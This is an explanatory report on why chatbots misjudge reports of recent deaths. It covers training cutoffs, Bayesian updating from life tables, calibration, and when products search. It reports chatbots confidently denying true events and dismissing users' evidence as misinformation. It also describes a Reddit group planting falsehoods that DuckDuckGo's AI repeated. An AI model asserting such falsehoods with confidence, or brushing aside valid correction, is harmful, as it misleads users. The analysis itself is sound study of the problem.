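# How language models weigh reports of recent deaths against what they learned in training

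## Why a model can believe that a dead person is alive

A language model, the kind of program behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, writes text by repeatedly predicting the next word or piece of a word. Its developer trains it on a very large collection of text that ends at some date, and it gets no newer information unless someone retrains it or gives it new text. If a person dies after that date, the model may answer questions as if the person were still alive, and it may keep doing so after the user shows it a news report of the death. A model that accepts every report makes the opposite error and will repeat false reports that living people have died.

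Dick Cheney, the former US vice president, died on 3 November 2025, and his death was widely reported the next morning. At about 11 a.m. on 5 November, the columnist Gary Abernathy asked ChatGPT for the date, and he prints the exchange in *I asked ChatGPT what day Dick Cheney died*. ChatGPT answered that Cheney "has not died" and gave his date of birth. When Abernathy typed "Wrong lol", it attributed the claim to viral posts and memes and said that whatever he had seen was "almost certainly satire, a misinterpreted obituary, or misinformation circulating online". He pasted a link to the New York Times story. ChatGPT reported an internal error in opening it, said there was no credible evidence of a death, and offered to check major news outlets. Abernathy suspected the paywall and tried a free Newsweek article. ChatGPT then replied "You're absolutely right", gave the correct date and cited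 Reuters, People and the Associated Press.

The model offered to check the news after two flat denials, which suggests that it had not searched until then. Abernathy does not name the model version. OpenAI's main model that autumn was GPT-5, and OpenAI's *GPT-5* model page gives its knowledge cutoff as 30 September 2024, about 13 months before Cheney died. If that was the model, its training data did not include his death.

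### How a stored belief forms

During training, the model assigns probabilities to the possible next words in a text. The training procedure then adjusts the model's weights, the billions of numbers that determine its output, to make the actual next word slightly more likely. The model comes to associate "Paris" with "capital of France" because the words often appear together, not because anyone entered the fact in a table. In this report, a *stored belief* is what the model answers from its weights alone, with no document in its input (papers call this "parametric knowledge"). The term does not imply that the model has a mind.

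Whether a model recalls a fact depends mostly on how often the fact appeared in its training text. In *Tracing Multilingual Factual Knowledge Acquisition in Pretraining*, Liu, Wang and colleagues (2025) followed the open model OLMo-7B through its training and tested it on 1,197 facts in 12 languages. For each fact, they counted the training documents that mention both the subject and the answer. At the last checkpoint, the logarithm of that count correlated with the probability of correct recall at r = 0.93. In English, a threshold of 108 documents separated recalled facts from the rest with 82% accuracy. The count only approximates how often a fact was stated, since a document can mention the subject and the answer without linking them. *Why Pretraining Fails to Share Cross-Lingual Knowledge* (2026) avoids that problem by inserting invented facts into the training text of small models a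 known number of times. Accuracy climbed quickly over the first 300 or so exposures and levelled off near 1,000.

Cheney appears in decades of text, but very little of it states that he is alive, because people write that about a public figure only when they have a special reason. The model learns that he is alive from present-tense verbs and the lack of an obituary.

In *Do Language Models Consistently Encode the Current Year?*, van Adrichem, Bhaskar and colleagues (2026) at Stanford gave models openings of the form "In 1960 there" and checked whether the next verb was in the past, present or future tense. They took the first year in which present and future forms outweighed the past as the model's implicit "now". Across 13 base models (models without chat training), it fell on average about 10 months from the end of the training text. The researchers then named a different year in the prompt.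 When asked the year, the models gave the new one in 94.6% of cases, but the year implied by their verbs changed to match in only 1.7%. A chatbot can therefore give today's date correctly and still write about the world as it was when its training text ended. The base models were small (the largest has 20 billion parameters) and the researchers did not test facts about people, so the study makes it plausible, but does not show, that a model would say Cheney is alive for the same reason.

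### Why the cutoff is blurred

The *training cutoff* is the date after which a model has little or no training text. The cutoff is not sharp, even though developers publish a single date for it.

A model can believe that a dead person is alive partly because much of its training text is old. In *Dated Data*, Cheng, Marone and colleagues (2024) introduced the term *effective cutoff* for the date of the version of a source that a model matches best. They took monthly versions of 5,000 heavily edited Wikipedia articles from 2016 to 2023 and measured which versions each model predicted most easily. The RedPajama models fitted versions from 2019 best, even though their developers had included a copy of Wikipedia from March 2023. Cheng and colleagues found that this happened because new web crawls contain a good deal of old material and deduplication software misses near-copies. When someone has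 died recently, the training text therefore contains the article with the date of death among many older copies in which the person is still alive.

Training data also contains less about the last months before a cutoff. People write about an event for years, and a collection that closes a month after the event includes only the first month of that writing. *Time Awareness in Large Language Models* (2024) reports that accuracy drops clearly as events approach the cutoff and gives this as the likely reason.

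*LLMLagBench* (Pęzik, Kaczyński and colleagues, 2025) measured the resulting boundaries directly. The language model DeepSeek-V3 extracted about 8,400 candidate questions from news articles published between 2021 and 2025. The researchers checked these by hand and kept 1,713 questions like "On what date did Adan Canto pass away?". Each tested model had to answer without help. DeepSeek-V3 scored every answer from 0 to 2 against the right one, and the researchers used a statistical procedure to find dates at which the average score dropped. The table shows three of the tested models.

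| Model | Cutoff the developer states | Cutoff the model gives when asked | Measured drops |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grok-4 (xAI) | November 2024 | late 2023 | November 2024, January 2025 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 (Anthropic) | January 2025 | April 2024 | February 2023, December 2024 |
| gpt-oss-120b (OpenAI) | July 2024 | September 2021 | September 2023 |

Grok-4 has a nearly sharp knowledge cutoff. Claude Sonnet 4 averaged 1.25 before February 2023, 0.93 from then to December 2024, and 0.05 afterwards; in the middle period it declined nearly half the questions. A death in mid-2024 is well before the model's stated cutoff, but the model may or may not have information about it. The OpenAI model declined only 32% of questions about events after its measured drop and attempted the rest. None of the three models gave its own cutoff correctly, so asking a chatbot for its cutoff is unreliable.

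Pęzik and colleagues also describe a flaw in their scoring that affects answers about deaths. The boxer George Foreman died on 21 March 2025. A model that answers "George Foreman is still alive as of 2025" could get a high score, because the scoring model may rate the statement as reasonable even when given the correct date.

A model can also have information from after its stated cutoff. In *Pitfalls in Evaluating Language Model Forecasters*, Paleka, Goel and colleagues (2025) call stated cutoffs "more of a guideline than a guarantee". They asked a version of GPT-4o with a stated cutoff of October 2023 when President Biden met Xi Jinping in 2023, and it replied that it had found no record of a meeting. When a line in the system prompt (the instructions and facts a developer places before every conversation) put its cutoff at November 2023, it gave the right date, 15 November. Paleka and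 colleagues concede that it may have guessed, since the press had already discussed a November visit in October. They add that later facts can also reach a model through the system prompt itself and through examples of preferred answers, which developers collect after the main training text. Anthropic reportedly used the system prompt to tell Claude who had won the presidency, but a system prompt can't list everyone who dies.

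Developers have become more open about the lack of a sharp training cutoff. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* model page gives a cutoff of 30 April 2026, but OpenAI's *Public Summary of Training Content for GPT-6 Astra* (2026) says that the web crawl ran to about May and that some data arrived as late as 6 August. Anthropic publishes two dates for each model, one for the end of its training data and one for its "reliable" cutoff. The *Claude Fable 5.1* page defines the reliable cutoff as the date through which knowledge is "most extensive and reliable", and both dates for that model are June 2026. For the older Claude Haiku 4.5, the reliable cutoff is February 2025, but Anthropic's *How up-to-date is Claude's training data?* says the training data runs to July, so deaths in those five months are thinly covered.

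### What a search adds

Most chatbots now come with a search tool. When the user asks a question, the model, or the product around it, makes a *search decision* about whether to look something up or answer from the weights. If it searches, it writes a query and sends it to a search engine. The tool then places the text of some results in the model's input, next to the question. These documents are called *retrieved reports*, and so is a news article that the user pastes in. The model then uses its weights and everything in its input to write an answer. Searching doesn't change the weights, so if the user opens a new conversation a minute later, the model still has the old stored belief.

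*Here’s the real reason your AI chatbot keeps getting things wrong*, an article in the technology magazine Stuff, calls search "a patch rather than a fix" because it helps only when the chatbot uses it. Pęzik and colleagues add that a system with search can fail to recognize that a question depends on the date. "Where does Dick Cheney live?" contains no hint of this, unlike "What day did Dick Cheney die?"

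The Times link failed at the fourth step of Abernathy's exchange. ChatGPT then claimed that no credible evidence existed, even though a page failing to open is not evidence about whether Cheney had died.

### Three kinds of conflict

Documents in a model's input can contradict what the model learned in training, or each other. *MillStone* (2025) credits a 2024 survey by Xu and colleagues with the usual division of knowledge conflicts into three types.

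A *context-memory conflict* is a contradiction between a document in the input and the model's stored belief. One occurs when a model that believes Cheney is alive is given the Newsweek article reporting his death. *Conflicts in Texts* (2025) lists updated information as a common cause of such conflicts.

A *conflict between reports* (called "inter-context conflict" in papers) is a contradiction among the documents themselves. *Navigating Epistemic Parity in LLM Agents* (2026) lists noise, outdated documents and deliberate misinformation as causes. A search for a person who died yesterday can easily return one obituary and nine profiles still written in the present tense.

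An *intra-memory conflict* is a conflict within a model's weights that leads it to give different answers to differently worded versions of the same question. *Where Knowledge Collides* (2026) attributes this mainly to contradictions in the training text. Such a conflict can arise over someone who died shortly before the training cutoff, because the model can learn both that the person is alive and that they have died.

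*Right Knowledge, Wrong Answer* (Hossain, Saha and colleagues, 2026) measured how often models prefer an older fact when they also know the newer one. It tested four open base models on 8,746 changes of office-holder, and kept only the cases in which a model could produce the newer name when the question included a date. Without the date, the models preferred the older name in 4% to 10% of those cases. The rate was highest for heads of state, at up to 23.5%. Adding a phrase like "As of 2024" recovered the newer name in 61% to 81% of the failures.

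Deployed chatbots can do much worse. *ViAdminShift* (Phan and Nguyen, 2026) tested models on Vietnam's reform of 1 July 2025, which cut the number of provinces from 63 to 34. At least 20 of the 67 models had learned about the reform in training, but 14 of those answered with only the new province on at most 11% of plain questions about old addresses. Adding only a date to the question raised that share to as much as 100% for some models. Putting today's date in the system prompt helped far less. With step-by-step reasoning switched off, 10 of 12 models still gave only the old province for at least 68% of questions.

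Neither team asked about deaths, but their results help assess a reader's advice, left under Abernathy's column, to always tell ChatGPT the current date. The advice is sound when the training text covers the death. If Abernathy was talking to GPT-5, the training text didn't cover it, so giving the date could at most have prompted a search.

### What sets a death apart

Death is permanent, whereas most other facts that go out of date can change again. A politician can lose an office and win it back, for example. A 2023 interview with Cheney is accurate but has no bearing on whether he was alive in November 2025, and the same is true of ten thousand such interviews. Once a death is certain, older articles that describe the person as alive are not evidence against it. A system that decides by counting the documents on each side will wrongly conclude that the person is alive as long as the old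 ones outnumber the new.

Texts that describe the person as alive will outnumber reports of the death for a long time. A model can learn that the current holder of an office will have a successor, because training text about an office usually names several holders in turn, but training text about a living person has only described that person as alive. The first report of the death contradicts all of that text, and it looks much like the many celebrity death hoaxes in the training text. If the report is true, it also changes other facts, such as who holds an office or whether somebody is still married.

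### Where the process can fail

A wrong answer about a death can come from any of these points:

1. The model gives a report the wrong weight for its source, too little for a national newspaper or too much for an anonymous post.
2. It doesn't search, or the search returns only pages from before the death, or the page that would settle the matter fails to open.
3. The report is in the input and the model answers from its stored belief anyway.
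4. The model calls a true report satire, fiction or a test.
5. Rules about real people and unconfirmed events lead it to hedge or decline when the evidence supports a plain answer.
6. It accepts the death and later takes that back, sometimes after nothing more than a user's objection.

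## How much a report of a death should change a belief

Judging whether a model has given a report of a death too little weight or too much requires a standard for how far the report ought to move a belief. Probability theory supplies one in Bayes' rule, which is easiest to use with odds. The odds of a claim are the probability that it is true divided by the probability that it is false, so a probability of 20% corresponds to odds of 1 to 4. In this form the rule is:

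odds after the report = odds before the report × likelihood ratio

The *likelihood ratio* is how much more probable the report is if the person has died than if the person is alive. With D for "dead", A for "alive" and R for the report, and reading the vertical bar as "given", the same rule is:

P(D | R) / P(A | R) = [P(D) / P(A)] × [P(R | D) / P(R | A)]

Evidence with a likelihood ratio of 1, such as an old interview with Cheney, changes nothing, however much of it there is.

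### A worked example

Before any report arrives, the best general guide to whether someone has died is their age and the time since the training cutoff. A life table gives the probability of dying within a year at each age. *United States Life Tables, 2024* (Arias, Xu and Tejada-Vera, 2026) gives 0.001856 for a man of 31 and 0.082267 for a man of 84. If both men were alive at the cutoff and one year has passed, the odds that they have died are about 1 to 538 for the younger man and 1 to 11 for the older.

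Suppose that if the man is dead, a search today turns up a report of his death with probability 0.95. If he is alive, a weak source such as an anonymous account carries a false report with probability 0.05, and established news outlets carry one with probability 0.0001. These three numbers are illustrative assumptions. They give a report from the weak source a likelihood ratio of 0.95 / 0.05 = 19 and a report from established outlets a ratio of 0.95 / 0.0001 = 9,500.

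Of 100,000 men aged 31, about 186 die within the year, and weak sources correctly report about 176 of those deaths. They also falsely report the deaths of 5% of the 99,814 survivors, or about 4,991 men, so only 176 of their 5,167 reports (3.4%) are true. Established outlets report the same 176 real deaths and only 10 false ones, so 94.6% of their reports are true.

| Age at the cutoff | Years since the cutoff | Probability of death before any report | After the weak report | After the strong report |
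|---|---|---|---|---|
| 31 | 1 | 0.19% | 3.4% | 94.6% |
| 31 | 3 | 0.58% | 10.0% | 98.2% |
| 84 | 1 | 8.2% | 63.0% | 99.9% |
| 84 | 3 | 24.9% | 86.3% | over 99.9% |

The same anonymous post makes the older man's death more likely than not but deserves little belief when it is about the younger man. The starting rates are fairly secure. The Social Security Administration's *Actuarial Life Table*, which uses 2023 data and a slightly different population, gives 0.0022 for the younger man and 0.083 for the older, and with those rates the post raises the probability of death to 4.0% and 63%. The younger man's result after a report from established outlets depends much more on a guess about how often they are wrong. If they falsely report a living man's death with probability 0.001 instead of 0.0001, the probability that he is dead falls from 94.6% to 64%. A life table averages over a population,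 so a known illness should raise the starting odds.

The calculation also depends on today's date. If a model assumes its cutoff was only a week ago, the starting probability for the man of 31 is about 1 in 28,000, and even the strong report raises it to just 25%. If it assumes that no time has passed, the starting odds are zero, and multiplying them by any likelihood ratio leaves them at zero. This matters to some degree because van Adrichem and colleagues found that models tend to write as if their training text had only just ended.

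Cheney was 84 when he died. If Abernathy was talking to GPT-5, about 13 months had passed since its training cutoff, and a man of that age has roughly a 9% chance of dying in that time, according to the life table. ChatGPT had Cheney's date of birth, which it printed, so its statement that he "has not died" was too confident even before anyone showed it a report.

### How often false reports appear

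Everything so far depends on how often living people are reported dead, which can be estimated from official figures. In *Social Security Provides Update about its Death Record* (2025), the US Social Security Administration states that it receives more than three million reports of deaths a year and that less than one-third of 1% are wrong. That is roughly 10,000 false reports a year at most, so in a country of about 340 million people, a living person has at most about a 1 in 34,000 chance of being falsely reported dead in a given year. The likelihood ratio needs this share of living people who are falsely reported dead, which people often confuse with the share of reports that are wrong. The agency's figure covers only errors that it found and had to correct, but it makes 0.0001 a reasonable guess for a careful institution.

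A social media post is weaker evidence that a celebrity has died when hoaxes are more common. *AI is fueling a surge in celebrity death hoaxes* (Smith, 2025) describes a Facebook image of the actor Jackie Chan lying in bed that convinced thousands of people that he had died. Chan had already been the subject of several death hoaxes in 2011, and the film database IMDb lists 60 actors who were falsely reported dead. Hoaxers usually want money, which they make by drawing readers to pages full of advertisements or by building up an account to sell. Death hoaxes are older than generative AI, and a website called Fake a Wish was producing fake death notices by 2012, but AI tools now make the pictures and obituaries easy to make. If these tools raise the chance of a false post about a living celebrity from 0.05 to 0.2, the likelihood ratio falls from 19 to 4.75. A post reporting the death of the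 man of 84 then raises the probability that he has died to 30% instead of 63%.

Walter Scheirer, a computer scientist at the University of Notre Dame, told Smith that hoaxers picked Chan partly because a rumour about a 71-year-old is easier to believe. The life table supports this, since a man of 71 is about 13 times as likely to die within a year as a man of 31. But if hoaxers choose older targets for this reason, false reports about older people are also more common, which lowers the likelihood ratio of any report that an older person has died. Age should therefore add less to a report's credibility than the life table alone suggests.

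A true report can also be about somebody else. In July 2025 the humour columnist Dave Barry found that Google's AI Overview, the summary above its search results, gave 20 November 2024 as the date of his death. According to PPC Land's *Google AI incorrectly declares journalist Dave Barry dead*, the system had confused him with a political activist of the same name who died in 2016. If a living person has a common name, the chance of finding a report of his death includes the chance of finding a namesake's obituary, which can be far higher than 0.0001 even in the best newspapers. The chance of such a mix-up is lower when the report also matches the person's age, occupation or photograph.

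An outlet's name in a text is also weaker evidence than a page on the outlet's own site. If a user pastes in an obituary with a New York Times byline, how much it should change a belief depends on how likely somebody is to produce such a text about a living person, and anyone can do that in a minute. *Evidence Integration in Large Language Models* (2026) found that a claimed source changes how much weight a model gives to a message even when nothing verifies the claim.

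### Copies of one story

The likelihood ratios of independent reports multiply. If two weak sources learned of the death separately, their combined ratio is 19 × 19 = 361, and the probability that the 31-year-old man has died rises from 3.4% with one report to 40% with two. A third independent source raises it to 93%. If the second and third sources copied the first, the probability stays at 3.4%.

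The likelihood ratio of a second report has to be calculated with the first report taken as given. A site that automatically republishes a news agency's stories will run a report of a death whether it is true or false, so its copy has a ratio of 1. A newspaper that phones the family before printing the story adds evidence, because it would probably have dropped the story if the family had denied it. *Copies Are Not Confirmations* (2026) points out that the two-source rule long used in newsrooms counts independent sources, not publications.

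A false rumour can spread widely without becoming more probable. During the war with Iran in March 2026, social media users claimed that the Israeli prime minister, Benjamin Netanyahu, was dead. Tuquero (2026), in *A narrative that Netanyahu died spread widely on social media*, reports that the phrase "Netanyahu is dead" appeared 218,580 times in nine days on six platforms. The count presumably includes posts that denied the rumour, and hardly any of the people posting could have known first-hand whether it was true. One claim, that Netanyahu's home had been attacked, apparently came from an Iranian news agency quoting a former weapons inspector's remarks on a Russian-backed channel. Another relied on an image of a statement supposedly posted by Netanyahu's office, but only one version of the image existed, and no news organization reported on the statement.

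The case of the search engine DuckDuckGo involved far fewer pages. In June 2026 its AI feature, Search Assist, told users that Donald Trump had died of rabies. Tom's Guide's *DuckDuckGo's AI falsely claimed Donald Trump died of rabies* traces the story to a Reddit group whose members post absurd falsehoods to mislead AI systems. A site called WKNA49 then ran it as news. Search Assist cited the WKNA49 article and a report from ABC News, but the AI Incident Database's *Incident 1644* describes the ABC report as unrelated. The ABC report therefore doesn't corroborate the WKNA49 article, and the only line of evidence begins with a joke on Reddit. DuckDuckGo said that Search Assist had been "deliberately tricked" and corrected the result.

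In principle, a system can avoid double counting by grouping reports by original source and keeping one from each group. *Double counting in LLM evidence fusion* (2026) compares several remedies of this kind with the exact Bayesian answer, and notes that simply telling a model to discount copies can also make it give less weight to evidence that is not a copy. *Evidence Integration in Large Language Models* found that most models already discount word-for-word repeats heavily, but news sites often reword what they copy, which makes the common origin harder to detect.

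### A search that finds no obituary

Finding no report is also evidence, and the same rule applies. The likelihood ratio is the probability of finding no report if the person has died, divided by the probability of finding none if the person is alive. On the assumptions above for established outlets, this is 0.05 / 0.9999, or about 1 to 20. If a search finds no report that the man of 84 has died, the probability that he has died falls from 8.2% to 0.45%.

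Fact-checkers treat a lack of news coverage as evidence against a reported death. In October 2026 a post claimed that the podcaster Ethan Klein had been found dead, and Lead Stories' *Fact Check* (2026) rejected the claim because no established news outlet had reported it. This inference is sound for a well-known entertainer and even stronger for Trump. DuckDuckGo's answer said Trump had died on 7 June, and the AI Incident Database dates the incident to 25 June. The chance that a US president could be dead for 18 days without any established outlet reporting it is close to zero, so the lack of other reports should have far outweighed the WKNA49 article.

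Finding no report of a death is weaker evidence that someone is alive when a report would have been hard to find. If the man of 84 is a retired teacher whose death would turn up in a search only 30% of the time, an empty result lowers the probability that he has died from 8.2% to just 5.9%. If the search tool returned an error, as with Abernathy's New York Times link, the likelihood ratio is 1. A death within the past day may not have reached the news yet, but according to the life table, a man of 84 has only about a 0.02% chance of dying on any given day.

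### The wording of the question

A user who types "What day did Dick Cheney die?" has usually heard that he is dead, so the question is itself evidence of his death. Suppose, again for illustration, that users are 50 times as likely to ask it about a dead man as about a living one of the same age and fame. Before any search, the question raises the probability of death from 8.2% to 82% for the man of 84, and to 8.5% for the man of 31. "Is Dick Cheney still alive?" is weaker evidence, because people also ask that about anyone old out of curiosity.

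Hoaxes prompt the same questions as real deaths do. On the actor Keanu Reeves's 62nd birthday in September 2026, posts captioned "1964–2026" led many people to think that he had died, and IBTimes UK used their question as a headline, *Is Keanu Reeves Dead?* (2026). Someone who asks because of such a post is passing on the rumour, so a model that counts both the question and the post counts one piece of evidence twice. A model can count a report separately from the question if the user could not have seen the report or if the outlet checked for itself.

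### Calibration and the Brier score

*Calibration* is the match between stated confidence and how often the statements turn out true. If a model gives a 63% probability of death in many cases, about 63% of those people should turn out to be dead. The Brier score, which the meteorologist Glenn Brier proposed in 1950 for weather forecasts, measures calibration and informativeness together. For N predictions it is

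Brier score = (1/N) × Σ (pᵢ − oᵢ)²

where pᵢ is the stated probability that person i has died, and oᵢ is 1 if the person has died and 0 if not. Lower is better. A model that gives Cheney's death a probability of 1% after the fact scores 0.98, one that gives it 99% scores 0.0001, and "fifty-fifty" always scores 0.25.

If the true chance of death is p and the model states q, its expected score is p(1 − q)² + (1 − p)q², which simplifies to (q − p)² + p(1 − p). The second term doesn't depend on what the model states, and the first is smallest when q = p, so the model gets its best expected score by stating the true chance, without exaggerating or hedging. In the worked example, with one year since the cutoff, the expected scores are as follows:

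| Case | Always deny (0%) | Always accept (100%) | State the Bayesian probability |
|---|---|---|---|
| Man of 31, weak report | 0.034 | 0.966 | 0.033 |
| Man of 31, strong report | 0.946 | 0.054 | 0.051 |
| Man of 84, weak report | 0.630 | 0.370 | 0.233 |
| Man of 84, strong report | 0.999 | 0.001 | 0.001 |

Flat denial does almost no harm in the first case and is about as bad as possible in the second and fourth. The third is the only case where a firm answer either way is clearly worse than an uncertain one.

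A perfectly calibrated model can still become more accurate by checking the news. If it ignores the news and gives every man of 84 an 8.2% probability of having died, it is perfectly calibrated, but its expected Brier score is 0.075. Searching the established outlets and updating correctly lowers the expected score to 0.004.

When users asked Microsoft's Copilot in 2024 which notable people had died that year, it included the broadcaster David Attenborough, who was alive, according to Windows Central's *Don't listen to Microsoft Copilot* (2024). It also gave 2024 as the year of several deaths that had happened earlier. Attenborough was 98, and the table by Arias and colleagues gives an American man of that age a 32% chance of dying within a year. That rate might make his name a plausible guess, but it isn't high enough to justify stating as fact that he had died.

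Chatbots mostly answer in sentences, so researchers have to convert their answers into probabilities before scoring them. In *Martingale Score*, He, Shirado and colleagues (2025) had a second language model read each answer and assign it a number from 0 to 1. They therefore scored the confidence a reader would take from the text, which may differ from any probability inside the model.

### When a belief should stay where it is

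He and colleagues build their measure on a further consequence of Bayes' rule, the *martingale property*: the average of the beliefs one might hold after seeing new evidence, weighted by how likely each is, must equal the belief one holds now. With b for the stated probability and Δb for its change, they write it as

E[Δb | b_prior = p] = 0

For the man of 84, the probability that he has died is 8.2% before the search. There is a 7.8% chance that the search will find a strong report and raise this to 99.9%, and a 92.2% chance that it will find none and lower it to 0.45%. The weighted average of the two results is also 8.2%. The belief will almost certainly change, but nobody with only the same information can expect it to rise or fall on average.

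If the direction of a change in belief is predictable, something was wrong with the starting belief or with the updating. Suppose a model's answers about elderly politicians shift towards "dead", on average, whenever it searches. Then it should have stated a higher probability of death from the start. He and colleagues look for the opposite pattern, in which a model becomes more convinced of whatever it already believed. Their score is the slope of a straight line fitted to predict the change in belief from the initial belief. The slope should be zero, but they found mostly positive slopes in forecasting, value-laden questions and reviews of academic papers.

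The property also means that both possible results of a test can't support the same claim. When Netanyahu missed a cabinet meeting on 11 March, some users took his absence as a sign that he was dead. When he gave a video press conference the next day, users counted six fingers on one hand and decided the video was an AI fake concealing his death. The Indian fact-checking site BOOM describes how the public and Grok, xAI's chatbot, declared each new video a deepfake, so people believed him less as he produced more evidence. Alberto Fittarelli of the Citizen Lab, a research group at the University of Toronto, said in *Netanyahu Posts ‘Proof of Life’ Video* (2026) that the risk from AI fakes "cuts both ways".

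A video deserves less weight because it could be fake, but it is evidence of death only if a dead prime minister's office would be more likely to release one than a living prime minister's. If a living leader facing such rumours posts a video with probability 0.95, and a government hiding his death fakes one with probability 0.3, a video is still about three times as likely if he is alive. Details of the video could change that ratio, but here they mostly suggested that Netanyahu was alive. Tuquero found that he had five fingers on each hand throughout the press conference, and the café in a later video published its own pictures of his visit.

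When no new evidence arrives, the likelihood ratio is 1 and the belief should stay the same. Abernathy's "Wrong lol" added almost nothing, because his question had already shown that he thought Cheney was dead. The one exception is that a person or model with limited time to think may overlook information it already has, such as the number of months since the training cutoff, and may reasonably change its answer on noticing it.

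The order in which evidence arrives shouldn't matter, because multiplication gives the same product in any order. After a strong report, the odds that the 84-year-old man has died are about 850 to 1. Bringing the odds back to even would take evidence that is about 850 times as probable if he is alive as if he is dead, such as a retraction by the outlets that reported the death.

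## Whether the model searches, and what the search returns

A report can change an answer only if it reaches the model's input. Many chatbots that seem to reject the news have answered from what they learned in training, without searching. The best-documented case is a public figure's capture rather than a death, but it changed the person's status just as abruptly.

### The Maduro test

On 3 January 2026, US forces attacked Caracas and captured the Venezuelan president, Nicolás Maduro. A little before 9 a.m. Eastern time that day, the magazine Wired asked four chatbots why the United States had invaded Venezuela and captured its leader. It used the free default versions of ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini, along with Perplexity, an AI search engine that advertises real-time answers.

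Slashdot's *The US Invaded Venezuela and Captured Nicolás Maduro* quotes the two incorrect replies. ChatGPT wrote "That didn't happen", stated that Maduro was still in power, and blamed the user's confusion on sensational headlines and social media misinformation. Perplexity replied that credible reporting did not support the question's premise and that Maduro "remains the Venezuelan president as of late 2025". The cognitive scientist Gary Marcus writes in *Why ChatGPT can’t be trusted with breaking news* that Claude and Google's chatbot did not make this mistake.

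Wired called the wrong answers "expected behavior" because the training cutoff of the ChatGPT version it used was September 2024. The Tow Center for Digital Journalism at Columbia University disagreed in CJR's *AI Chatbots Can Search the Web—So Why Don’t They?* (2026). On 5 January, the center asked ChatGPT the same question, and ChatGPT searched the web and answered correctly. OpenAI is unlikely to have retrained the model in two days, so the Tow Center concluded that the problem was "inconsistent decisions about when to activate Web search tools".

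That conclusion rests on one question asked on each date. By 5 January there were many more articles to find, and OpenAI may have adjusted the product in the meantime. A commenter on Slashdot's summary wrote that ChatGPT, Gemini and Copilot were all giving up-to-date answers by the afternoon of 3 January, which would shorten the gap to a few hours. The cutoff alone can't explain the denial, since it was the same on both dates. It is less certain that ChatGPT skipped the search that morning. It may have searched and found too little, although the quoted reply doesn't mention any search results.

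Perplexity's spokesperson, Jesse Dwyer, told Wired that the system had flagged the question as "likely fraud". According to CJR, the flag led the system to use less computing on the answer, which may then have relied on old data. If the question's content triggered the flag, rather than some detail of how it was submitted, then the system checked a true event less because it sounded like a hoax. A question about an unexpected death could easily trigger the same flag.

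A low starting probability was more reasonable for Maduro's capture than for Cheney's death, because foreign armies very rarely capture sitting presidents, whereas men of 84 often die within a year. But a low starting probability only justifies demanding strong evidence, not skipping a search that takes a few seconds, particularly when the user's question suggests that something has happened.

### How a product decides to search

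OpenAI's *Searching the web with ChatGPT* says that ChatGPT "may search the web automatically" when a question would benefit from current information. Another version of the page has "will" instead of "may". Users can also force a search by picking Search from the tools menu. CJR describes automated routing systems that select tools based on signals from the prompt and its context. Platforms don't search for every question because a live search uses computing power and makes the user wait. The companies don't disclose how the routing works, and it probably changes often.

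Sometimes the model has no working search tool. A user may have reached a usage limit. In a company account, an administrator can switch search off, and according to OpenAI's help pages, one role set to "Off" overrides any other role that allows search. Developers who build products on OpenAI's models have to enable the search tool themselves, so the same model may search in one app and not in another. An early tester of Gemini 3 had left the search tool off when the model denied that the year was 2025.

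A model with a search tool may not use it if it is confident in a stored belief. CJR suggests that a model may wrongly infer that its training data is enough to answer a question that needs fresh information. Under the Brier score, a model that gives a death the probability p can expect a search to improve its score by at most p(1 − p), which is 0.075 for the man of 84. If the model's stored belief puts the probability of his death at 0.1%, the expected gain is only 0.001. A product that weighed the benefit of each search against its cost would skip this one because the model underestimates the chance that he has died.

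Rules that decide when to search based on how often facts change can also miss deaths. Dejan's *Claude System Internals*, a commercial blog post, prints a rule from an extracted Claude prompt that calls for an immediate search if the information changes daily or monthly, or if the question contains a word like "current" or "latest". The question "Where does Dick Cheney live?" contains no such word, and whether he is alive changes only once, not daily or monthly.

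A user can often tell whether a chatbot searched. OpenAI notes that answers based on a search may include citations that the user can open. If the chatbot flatly denies a death and provides no links, it is probably relying on what it learned in training, and asking it to search is more useful than arguing with it.

### Instructions to search first

A developer can try to override the model's confidence with an instruction in the system prompt. Anthropic appears to have done so in April 2026, but the evidence comes from copies of the prompt that users say they extracted from the product and that Anthropic has not published.

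*Claude Opus 4.7 — System Prompt Diff*, by the GitHub user elvec1o, compares a copy of the system prompt for Claude Sonnet 4.6 from 20 March with one for Claude Opus 4.7 from 17 April. The later copy has a new block called "search_first" at the top of the section on Claude's behaviour. *claude-opus-4.8 and claude-fable-5 claude.ai system prompt diff* gives the full text of such a block. It tells Claude to search before answering any factual question about the present-day world and states that "Claude's confidence on topics is not an excuse to skip search". It also tells Claude to search "instead of answering from its priors and offering to check". This last instruction rules out what ChatGPT did when it told Abernathy that Cheney was alive and then offered to look at the news. The block occurs only once in this second comparison, apparently in the Opus 4.8 prompt, so the newer Fable 5 may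 not have it.

The published core prompts do not contain this block. The Opus 4.7 prompt in Anthropic's *System Prompts* (2026) tells Claude to answer questions about current events with the latest information it has, say that this may be outdated, and direct the person to web search. The 1 September prompt in Anthropic's *System-Prompts für Claude Fable 5.1* (2026) gives much the same advice. Both also tell Claude not to confirm or deny claims about later events that it can't check.

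The extracted and published versions can both be genuine. Anthropic's published prompts leave out the tool descriptions that the model also receives (Willison, *Changes in the system prompt between Claude Opus 4.6 and 4.7*, 2026). Willison later asked Fable 5.1 about a rule missing from its published prompt, and it answered that the product adds separate blocks for whichever features are on, including guidelines for web search (*Claude’s new system prompt really doesn’t want to reproduce song lyrics*, 2026). The model could be wrong about its own input, but its answer would explain why the search rules don't appear on Anthropic's page.

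The published prompts for Sonnet 4.6, Opus 4.7 and Fable 5.1 give elected officials or current officeholders as examples of information that may be out of date, but they don't list deaths among the events to look up. *Claude Opus 4.7 System Prompt*, an extracted copy from 4 May 2026, tells Claude to search before responding about "specific binary events (such as deaths, elections, or major incidents)". It also calls for a search when a question looks settled but uses the present tense, which would cover "Where does Dick Cheney live?".

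There is little public evidence on how much such instructions help. Anthropic tested whether Claude searched when asked about elections, using more than 200 prompts about the US midterms, each in three variations. According to a blog post by Gaugr, Opus 4.7 searched for 92% of the questions about candidates and Sonnet 4.6 for 95%. Sonnet 4.6 had the slightly higher rate even though its prompt in March had no search-first block, if the extracted copies are accurate. This doesn't show that the block is useless, because the models differ and the test may not have used the consumer prompts. Some of Anthropic's sample questions also mention "2026" or "current", which makes it easy to recognize that a search is needed. A question that only assumes someone is alive has no such cue, so the search rate for deaths is probably lower than 92%.

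### What comes back from a search

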